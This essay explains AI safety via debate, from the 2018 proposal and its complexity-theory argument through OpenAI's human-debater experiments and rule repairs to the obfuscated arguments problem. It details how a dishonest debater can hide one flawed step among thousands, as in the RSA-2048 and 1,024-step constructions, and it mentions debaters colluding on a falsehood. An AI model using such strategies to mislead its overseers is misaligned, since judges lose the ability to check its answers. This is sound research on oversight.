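# How confidence in AI safety via debate changed after the obfuscated arguments problem

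## What was debate expected to do, and how sure were its proponents?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that have become too capable for people to check directly. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge picks the one that argued better, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers now class it as a form of scalable oversight, the term for methods of supervising such systems accurately.

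In 2019 and 2020, the people developing debate tested it with human debaters and ran into what they later called obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can find the faulty step. How much damage this did depends on what debate's proponents had expected of it and how sure they had been.

### The supervision problem and the game

People train AI systems partly by grading their output. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. When nobody can perform the task, a person may still recognize a good performance; Irving and colleagues gave the example of a robot doing a backflip. Grading fails when an answer to a still harder task looks right but contains a flaw too subtle for the grader to notice. Training on such grades produces answers that look good to graders, whether or not they are good.

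A second system could look for the flaw. But a grader who misses real flaws may also believe invented ones, so the first system needs a chance to answer the criticism, the second needs a chance to reply, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that he had long thought it ridiculous to pile explanations on explanations in this way. After AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, he noticed that if each layer's job is to find fault with the layer below, the process becomes a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Machine learning had just become very good at such games.

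In a debate, two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The debaters can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing itself many thousands of times, as Go programs do. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdict and replace the judge most of the time. After training, a user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer without holding a debate, because the model has learned to open with answers it can defend.

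Both debaters may give the same answer, and the proponents hoped that good play would often end that way. The "honest debater" is whichever side defends the correct answer, and the "dishonest debater" is whichever side defends a wrong one. Neither debater is told to lie, except in experiments where researchers assign these roles.

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems decisive until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never lists every consideration that bears on holidays. A debater that gives up on Alaska halfway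 through and proposes Hawaii loses, even if Hawaii is a good choice, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

### Why one path is supposed to vouch for the whole tree

The full case for any answer is much bigger than the exchange the judge reads. It forms an argument tree, in which a claim splits into subclaims that split again until the pieces are simple enough to judge. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is six levels deep, there are a million pieces at the bottom. The debaters reach only one of them, by recursion, which means picking one subclaim in each round and making it the subject of the next.

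In a debate, one piece of a million-piece argument can be useful evidence because an opponent who wants to win chooses it, whereas a piece drawn at random would be worthless. If the top claim is false, then either a subclaim or the step that combines the subclaims must be false too. An opponent who knows which part is false attacks it, and the defender has to break it down further. This repeats until they reach something false that is simple enough for the judge to recognize as false. So if a strong opponent has tried its best and the path still ends in something sound, there was probably no flaw to find. Irving compared this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur cannot evaluate their moves, and the right opening depends on a huge tree of continuations, but a single game between strong players is decent evidence about which side had the better position.

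Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI after the paper appeared, stressed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a debate transcript does not persuade in the way a good essay does. The judge takes unchallenged claims on trust, so a win counts as evidence only on the assumption that the other side would have raised the relevant objections.

Debate grew out of Christiano's earlier idea of amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result. Both methods rely on an enormous tree of subquestions or arguments that nobody writes out in full. Amplification needs a human to think of the right subquestions, while debate leaves this to an opponent who is trying to win.

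### The theorem and its premise

Irving and colleagues supported this informal argument with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Later work on debate also uses terms from this field.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows like some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or cube. If the number of steps grows exponentially instead, each added symbol multiplies the work, which soon becomes more than any computer can handle. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. In the analogy with debate, P stands for what the judge could work out alone.

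NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that someone can check in polynomial time, however hard it was to find. For example, a large Sudoku grid may take very long to fill in, but a completed one is quick to check. MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is similar but lets the checker use coin tosses and accept a small chance of error. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but cannot be trusted, sends a single proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Unlike in debate, no second prover challenges Merlin. Debate's proponents later lowered their estimate of what the method could reach to MA.

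PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position is a PSPACE problem, because a program can try each line of play in turn and reuse the same memory. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Later versions of debate, which used a device called cross-examination, were intended for this class. In the sequence P, NP, MA, PSPACE, NEXP, each class contains the ones before it.

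Now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have said and outputs yes or no. With no debaters there is only H(q), and the judge can settle the problems in P. Add one system that tries to convince the judge, and the question becomes whether there is a statement x such that H(q, x) says yes. That is NP. Add an opponent, and it becomes whether there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) still says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

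∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The formula means that there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every reply to that, and so on, the judge ends up saying yes. With a fixed number of turns, debate can solve problems a fixed number of levels above NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula covers all of PSPACE. Theorem 1 of "AI safety via debate" is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves it. The proof takes two lines because a textbook theorem already states that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this kind. The paper's contribution was to interpret the formula as a debate.

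The proponents' expectations combined two guarantees that later work separates, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a debater with a wrong answer can be beaten. The idealised game provides both, because the side arguing "yes" has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and the other side has one if it is false. The proponents expected to find honest answers at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

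Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem by counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. It must also state how many lie below 500,000, which fixes its count for each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the honest debater names a half with a wrong count. The dishonest debater must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds of this, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can correctly settle a question about a million numbers by adding, subtracting and testing whether that one number is prime.

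At each step, however, the honest debater had to name the half with the wrong count, and it needed the right count to do so. This is trivial below a million. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the judge's work is still easy, but no known method would let the debaters do theirs. Even a debater that knew the correct total, but nothing about the parts, could only guess at each split, and one wrong guess would leave it attacking a true claim.

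The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that its debaters have unlimited computing power. *AI safety via debate* states this assumption openly, calls the complexity results "analogies only", and says that trainable systems are not expected to solve all of PSPACE. It draws a narrower conclusion from the theorem. If debate falls short, the limit could lie in the models and in people's ability to train them, and not necessarily in a weak training signal from a weak judge.

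A second gap is that in theory one can choose a judge to suit the problem, while in practice debate has to work with the abilities human judges already have. *AI safety via debate* responded that debate should work above some threshold of judging ability, and that experiments would be needed to find out whether people meet it.

### Pixels, cats and dogs

"AI safety via debate" made the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper described this as an empirical matter that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Its proponents' other hopes depended on this claim. They hoped that at every equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, that ordinary training methods would find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so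 nobody would have a reason to prefer the unsafe kind.

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so the paper's only machine experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to guess the digit from four or six lit pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them.

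| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to shift its claim | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% that people quote is real, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. With random pixels, the judge had to pick one digit out of ten. When the liar had committed to a digit, the judge only had to say which of two digits looked more likely. In return, the experiment tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. The middle column, debate without that commitment, is the closer comparison, since the judge again chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted for the liar. Debate still helped, by 15 points with six pixels and about 11 with four. Making the liar commit in advance added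 nearly as many points again with six pixels and more than twice as many with four. That fits the theory, in which a debater has to declare its position at the start and keep to it.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. "AI safety via debate" tentatively attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels. The natural way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a dark spot where an 8 would be lit, and the rule prevented this.

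Each debater in the experiment was an untrained search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move, with full access to the judge it was trying to sway. "AI safety via debate" describes this as modelling the limit of debate agents with no generalisation error. The experiment therefore tested whether a weak judge can benefit from nearly ideal debaters, and found that it can for handwritten digits. It could not test what happens when a task is too hard for the debaters, because choosing at most six pixels to reveal never was.

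The group also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two human debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. For example, the honest player might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar might answer that it is a blade of grass. The honest player then says that there should be green above or below it, and theVP exchange continues until it comes down to one pixel that the liar cannot explain away. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, reported that the honest player tended to win these informal games among colleagues. A year later, Irving and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a judge could easily spoil the game by asking both players to name as many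 details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. The liar would fall behind because he has to make things up, but a machine might not have that trouble. Irving and Askell did not know whether the honest player's success would carry over.

### What the authors doubted

The 2018 paper gives more space to reasons for worry than to reasons for hope, and most of the worries concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already like. They may lose track of a long debate even when each step is simple. Many sound judgements come from weighing a dozen weak pieces of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. The authors were not sure that focusing on a single consideration gives the right verdict in such cases.

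Other worries concerned training. Two debaters might both become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither had faced one recently, and then lose to the next lie. Debate might need more computing power than training a system to answer directly, in which case developers in a hurry would skip it. The authors also conceded that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", but argued that the obvious fixes made matters worse. For instance, if both debaters were rewarded for agreeing on the truth, they could collude on a consistent falsehood, since the people running the game have no independent test of honesty.

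Irving and colleagues gave two short paragraphs to the doubt that turned out to matter most, which was whether debate would work when play is less than optimal. They wrote that "optimal play is unachievable for any practical system", so everything depends on how debaters behave near the optimum. They hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead anyone, and they called this hope "far from a solid argument". In their closing list of future work, they wrote that a better theory would have to drop several simplifications, including unlimited computing power and judges that never err.

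They did not describe how a dishonest debater might exploit its opponent's limits. A passage elsewhere in the paper comes close, describing an imagined debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other defends the lemma, and they work down to a single inference that a layperson can check. The paper then questions whether a layperson really could check it, since it might be full of words like "functor", and admits that readers will feel uneasy. It does not address how the critic knew which lemma was wrong.

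In a March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said he was optimistic mainly because even a short debate can cover a great deal. A debater can choose from a vast number of replies, so the opening answer has to be chosen with the best one in mind. He also acknowledged that debaters might be too weak to find that reply. Suppose the debate is about whether any black swans exist, and there is exactly one in the world. The honest debater wins by pointing to it, but if that debater is too weak to find it, the side falsely claiming that there are none wins. Irving said that the case for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong", that real debaters would not be infinitely strong, and that there was a lot of subtlety still to work through.

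The black swan story shows how a true answer can lose because a fact is hard to find. It stops short of the obfuscated arguments problem, which was discovered later, because nobody in the story creates the difficulty on purpose. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that debate would fail on questions nobody was strong enough to answer anyway, and that stronger models would reduce the problem.

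When the interviewer asked for reasons to be pessimistic, Irving mentioned the strength of the debaters again but spent more time on other problems. One debater should be able to point into the other's "thoughts" and show that it believed something different from what it said, but nobody had the tools for that. Debate also handles intuition badly. A model trained on decades of weather records may correctly predict rain tomorrow but be unable to give a chain of reasons. Even a question about the average height of the world's population is awkward to debate, because the natural approach is to split humanity in half over and over. Irving thought it would be "super embarrassing" if an elaborate safety scheme could not quickly answer a trivial statistics question. He said the most important reason for concern was that humans are flawed.

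### How sure were they?

"AI safety via debate" gives no probability that debate would succeed, and neither do OpenAI's announcement, Irving's interview or the article with Askell. The proponents' confidence at the time therefore has to be inferred from their wording.

Debate's proponents consistently described it in hopeful but hedged terms. OpenAI said in its announcement that it believed debate "or a similar approach" could eventually help train systems for tasks far beyond human ability, but warned that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements. The paper concluded that, for natural language, debate was still only a proposal. Irving explained to an interviewer how a system that played the game well would end up sharing human values if honesty was the winning move, then added, "Those are large assumptions." He also said that researchers can either work on one piece of the safety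 problem at a time or propose a scheme that might solve all of it. Such schemes usually fail to solve the whole problem, he said, but they help show which pieces are missing. He regarded debate as one of these schemes. This is probably the closest he came to estimating debate's chances, and the estimate is modest.

Christiano was no surer that debate would work. In an October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers organisation with a podcast, he left open whether honesty is the best strategy in a debate. Even setting aside human bias, his chief worry was whether the structure of debate favours accurate answers or only answers that are easy to defend for some other reason. He asked listeners to imagine a clever person who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists who disagree about the outcome of a particle accelerator experiment. He could picture this working, and he found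 the prospect "incredibly intimidating". He was still "reasonably optimistic" that a careful judge could start with easy questions and build up to hard ones. He also thought it very likely that debate and amplification would either both work or both fail, so his view of amplification is some evidence of his view of debate. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, describes him as relatively optimistic about amplification.

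Irving and Askell set out a research programme to address the uncertainty. Their working hypothesis was that optimal play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, yields true and useful answers. They thought that if the judge's ability was above some threshold, debate would remove bias and amplify that ability. Below the threshold, debate would magnify the judge's weaknesses, and the best debater might be a malicious one. They said it was unclear whether people are above the threshold, and that the idea of a threshold was itself only an intuition. Since machines could not yet debate in ordinary language, they proposed recruiting social scientists to design experiments with humans in all the roles.

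The researchers had already held a few expert debates in their office, and one of them failed. The question was whether two complexity classes, P and its randomised counterpart BPP, are probably equal. A layperson judged the debate and picked the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question early on but said too little for the honest debater to notice. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. The researchers were careful not to treat either debate as data. The remedy in this case was a change to the rules, and at that stage it was natural to expect that rule changes would fix other failures too.

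The proponents' research programme was mostly about judges: how good people are by default, whether training helps, and whether some people are much better at it than others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses the debaters only briefly. According to the paper, answers will get worse if debaters are bad at foreseeing which arguments will win, but there is hope that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are evenly matched. The paper then sets the debaters' ability aside "for now", and this ability was the least examined part of the case for debate. Proponents had an argument for why a well-matched honest debater should win when both sides play perfectly, but only a hope that the same would be true when they play imperfectly.

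Debate's proponents wanted to find out if they were wrong. They wrote that a failed test would give the field time to switch to other methods. They also wrote that a failure might be easier to believe than a success, because an approach that works on simple tasks with human debaters could still break down with advanced AI.

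## What did the human experiments find?

In the 2018 cat-and-dog game, the honest player could see the whole picture and so could tell what the liar had invented. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on questions where the debaters could rely only on their own understanding. The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. Human experts stood in for the AI debaters, and laypeople judged.

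In *Writeup*, their account of those six months, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the idea with the example of an employer who knows no physics and hires a physicist. If some set of rules let the employer reliably reward good answers, similar rules might work for training a machine with superhuman knowledge of physics. If no rules worked with a human physicist, the machine would probably be hard to train too.

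### Physics puzzles and a high bar

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a careful grasp of the concepts. One puzzle is about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air in the bubble weighs next to nothing.)

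The researchers wanted puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. They avoided formal mathematics, where they were fairly confident that debate would work. A question about slinkies caused trouble because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain the behavior seen in videos, and debate can't work when a debater's only reason for an answer is that a video shows it.

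The team first planned a fairly conventional experiment in which two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would read the transcripts and pick a winner, and the team would compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often judges chose correctly before reading anything, and the harder one was how often they did so after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and took about an hour.

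Better judges had not been enough, and the team stopped comparing debate with baselines. It now wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved also had to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, an honest debater can always steer towards the flaw, so honesty should win almost every time. A format that raised accuracy from 55% to 65% would measurably beat a baseline if enough people judged it, but dishonest debaters would still win about a third of the time, and training would reinforce whatever they were doing. The higher target was also quicker to test, because a few failed debates could show that a format wasn't ready, and the team could then change the rules and try again.

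For Barnes and colleagues, a positive result would be a debate structure that kept working on the hardest questions and against the most devious dishonest strategies they could devise. A negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem showing why debate can't work for some class of questions, but they would also accept a question together with a dishonest strategy that reliably won. They added that even a positive result might leave them unsure about debaters more skilled than humans.

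To find devious strategies, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people who were good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. They would debate physics puzzles and a few probability paradoxes against trained honest debaters, who would be paid $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. If the first recruits found no holes in the debate mechanism, the team would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. At that point Barnes and the team still thought that an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised a bit should win.

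Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* (December 2020) that the team gave candidate judges a short test of critical reasoning and a quiz of easy physics problems. To qualify, a judge had to get all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but couldn't work out the answer on their own.

### Repairs to the rules

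The free-text debates failed first because the dishonest debater could avoid committing to an answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side didn't want to answer, so it asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had addressed. Barnes told AXRP that a more alert judge would not necessarily have solved this. Someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't know which alleged mistake to look into, so the rules should let the debaters, who do know, choose.

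The remedy was a fixed, recursive structure. In the late-2019 version, each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and both write at the same time so that neither controls how the question is framed. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest side choose which one. The judge rules only on the last round, which should be very narrow, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

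A dishonest debater can also mislead by making only true claims that together suggest a wrong conclusion. An honest debater who has to attack one of those claims then has no false one to choose. So the team added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims favour, and the honest debater could recurse on that question instead. Judges also began ruling on which of two answers to a question was better, rather than on whether statements were true, because it is unclear whether a statement like "the king of France is bald" is false or merely odd when France has no king.

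Ambiguity took more work to address. Debaters have little room to define their terms, and recursion strips away context, so a phrase can mean different things in different branches of the argument. The team noticed this in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but this doesn't imply a spill, because the total displacement may not have risen. A rise in the displacement of ice and air together would cause a spill, but that displacement doesn't rise. The dishonest debater could say it meant ice and air when the honest debater attacked the step from displacement to spilling, and only the ice when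 the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement. Honest debaters could not reliably explain this switch to a lay judge in the space they had.

Cross-examination stopped debaters from switching between meanings of an ambiguous term. Each time a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved. The opponent can question the copy later, and it doesn't know what has happened in the debate since. If the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy can't know which meaning will turn out to be convenient. If it consistently says just the ice, the honest debater quotes that answer and attacks the step to spilling. If it consistently says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and doesn't sink. If repeated questions get different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

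Barnes and colleagues gave a smaller example too, with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, but a dishonest debater says there are five, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach its total. If it doesn't, there is only one, 7. A saved copy of the dishonest debater has to pick a meaning, and the honest debater then knows where to attack.

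Barnes recalled on AXRP that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. The idea of questioning an earlier version of the debater came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Nobody can save a copy of a human, so the debaters relied on good faith. An opponent surprised by an answer could go back to where the term in question first came up and replay the debate from there. Another option was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

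Cross-examination also raised debate's theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP. The original PSPACE result requires arguments that fit into a transcript the judge can read. Some computations run for exponentially many steps and use a memory too large to write out in the debate. A dishonest debater who misreports the result of such a computation can only loosely describe its states at the beginning, middle and end, and a huge number of exact states may fit each description. The honest debater can't say which half contains the error, because its opponent hasn't committed to an exact middle state.

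With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a saved copy for any single bit of any state. If the copy's answers are consistent, they amount to a complete, exponentially long record of the computation, which nobody has to write out. The honest debater can find the bad step by repeatedly halving that record. If the answers are inconsistent, the judge can see the contradiction. A judge who spot-checks an exponentially long proof in this way can solve NEXP problems. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 post that sorts safety proposals by complexity class, accordingly lists plain debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP.

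As in 2018, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also requires the honest debater to know how its opponent would answer, which the team hoped to achieve by running both debaters on one model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but its opponent, another copy, can't predict them. This would be a drawback of the method used to reach NEXP, since the 2018 proposal was based on the expectation that honest answers would be found at an equilibrium.

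If the rules choose at random which debater decides where to recurse next, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets the chance, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can settle. A dishonest debater that can always force a draw makes debate as useless as one that always wins. The team therefore introduced recursion payments, which require a debater to give up a small part of its score to choose where to recurse. The debate ends when neither debater is willing to do so. An honest debater that knows where the mistake is will give up score a few times, expose the mistake and win the score back, while a dishonest debater that attacks a sound argument keeps losing score without finding a mistake.

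Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, so training debaters to win teaches them overconfidence. The team switched to a proper scoring rule, under which people score best on average by stating the probability they believe. With a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, it gains about 2 points and loses almost 11. The team also proposed training debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

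The last rule change was for claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and together rule out the honest answer. The honest debater is confident of its answer for other reasons, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but it doesn't know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance, it hides what it knows. Under the revised rules, it judges B on the assumption that A is true, so it can give A a 50% chance and B, given A, a 0% chance. This shows that A and B can't both be true, though the honest debater still can't say which claim is false.

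### The failure that remained

The repairs helped an honest debater that could find the flaw once its opponent could no longer shift its position. A 2019 debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther than the other gave an early sign that the honest debater might not find the flaw. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the two had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue for one pipe. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

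A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more compelling. But debate was meant to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other, because they can't be expected to do that well in fields they don't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later named this the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. The argument fails because a few of its steps are flawed, but neither debater knows which ones, and there are so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find a flawed one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed. The definition also requires that the honest debater cannot convince the judge to trust its own argument more by arguing that the opponent would have found any flaw in it.

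An expert can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong, usually because they have a separate reason to reject the conclusion. For example, a physicist who has solved a problem by conservation of energy may have no opinion about the individual steps of a long argument about forces that reaches a different answer.

### A number nobody can split

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two very large primes. Recovering the primes from their product is so hard that some widely used encryption relies on that difficulty. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, citing a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and a proof that the test is reliable.

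The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor of RSA-2048 seems as likely to be below X as above it. It then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times.

So the honest debater has to say that one of the two claims must be wrong, because its own proof is good. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof. However long the debate runs, it ends at a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls almost certainly correct. That claim is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is correct except in the very rare debate that lands on a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a version with many intervals instead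 of two halves. The dishonest debater declares every interval free of factors, at most two of these declarations are false, and the opponent can do no better than check them all.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If a capable opponent finds no mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on a problem like factoring. Other cases are less clear, and Barnes and Christiano noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

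### One false step in 1,024

A second construction works for any false claim and makes it easy to see how quickly the flaw gets lost. It uses "if" as logicians do, so that "if D then Z" is false only when D is true and Z is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks some statement A that both debaters consider a coin toss, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A, then F.

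F follows from these two steps. If A is true, step 2 is false, and if A is false, step 1 is false. So exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be false.

The honest debater must attack one of these claims, and the dishonest debater must defend it. The dishonest debater can defend any claim Z by picking a new coin-toss statement D and splitting Z into two parts, "if D, then Z" and "if the first part is true, then Z". Together, the two parts imply Z. If Z is true, both parts are true. If Z is false, exactly one part is false, but neither debater can tell which because neither knows whether D is true. When Z is false, each further level of splitting doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. There are 4 claims after two levels, 32 after five and 1,024 after ten.

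The honest debater can follow all of this and still lose. At each level it has to choose between two steps without knowing which one leads to the false step. It has to guess right ten times in a row to get there, which happens in one debate out of 1,024, so the dishonest debater wins about 99.9% of the time. Even if the judge ordered debates on a hundred different final steps, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing the false one. The original case for debate relied on a strong opponent to steer towards any flaw in a tree of a million pieces. This tree reaches that size after twenty levels, and the opponent can't steer because it doesn't know which branch contains the flaw.

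Debates about counting can fail in the same way when the debaters have only estimates. In the 2018 example with primes, the honest debater knew the right count for every part of the range. Barnes and colleagues described debaters who know the total for a large range but can count exactly only in small ones. If the dishonest debater overstates the total by eight, it can spread the excess evenly as it splits the range, so each half looks only slightly too high. After ten splits, roughly eight of the 1,024 small ranges have wrong counts. An honest debater who guesses at every split reaches a wrong count less than 1% of the time.

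In a real debate, a judge would wonder what a random coin-toss statement had to do with icebergs, so Barnes and Christiano described a method for debates in ordinary language. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is relevant to the question and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right and have about even odds if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough to help the case if the judge accepts it when it's false. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then repeats this one level down. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

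Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws in these trees except by looking at every node. At all the early branch points, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake.

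### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Suppose instead that a long argument is sound, that its conclusion depends on every step, and that both debaters know the conclusion is right. The dishonest debater says there must be a flaw somewhere but that it can't tell where. Any step the judge checks is correct. In an obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps and one flaw, a step picked at random is also correct 99.9% of the time. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a correct step and two debaters who disagree about whether the rest can be trusted.

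The judge could accept a long argument unless somebody exhibits a flaw in it, but then obfuscated arguments win and debate is no longer sound. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that an opponent insists is flawed, honest debaters who need long arguments lose, and debate is no longer complete. Checking every step would avoid both outcomes, but as Barnes and Christiano pointed out, anyone able to do that doesn't need a complicated debate. The two sides could write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human check them.

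For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew up trees for honest arguments. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in. The debaters hardly disagreed about any of the final steps, and the widest gap was between nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Yet such small doubts compound in a long argument. If thirty independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 29%.

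Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it isn't how the debater came to believe anything. But this is often true of an honest debater's argument too, because experts rely on shortcuts and instincts that they would have to justify to a layperson. What they say in a debate may be much longer than the reasoning they actually used.

An expert might also sense that an argument is oddly roundabout. Barnes said on AXRP that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy if it didn't use energy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Lay judges would be in that position with most of the questions debate is meant for, and an expert's feel for a subject is hard to turn into short claims that a lay judge can check.

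### How good is the evidence?

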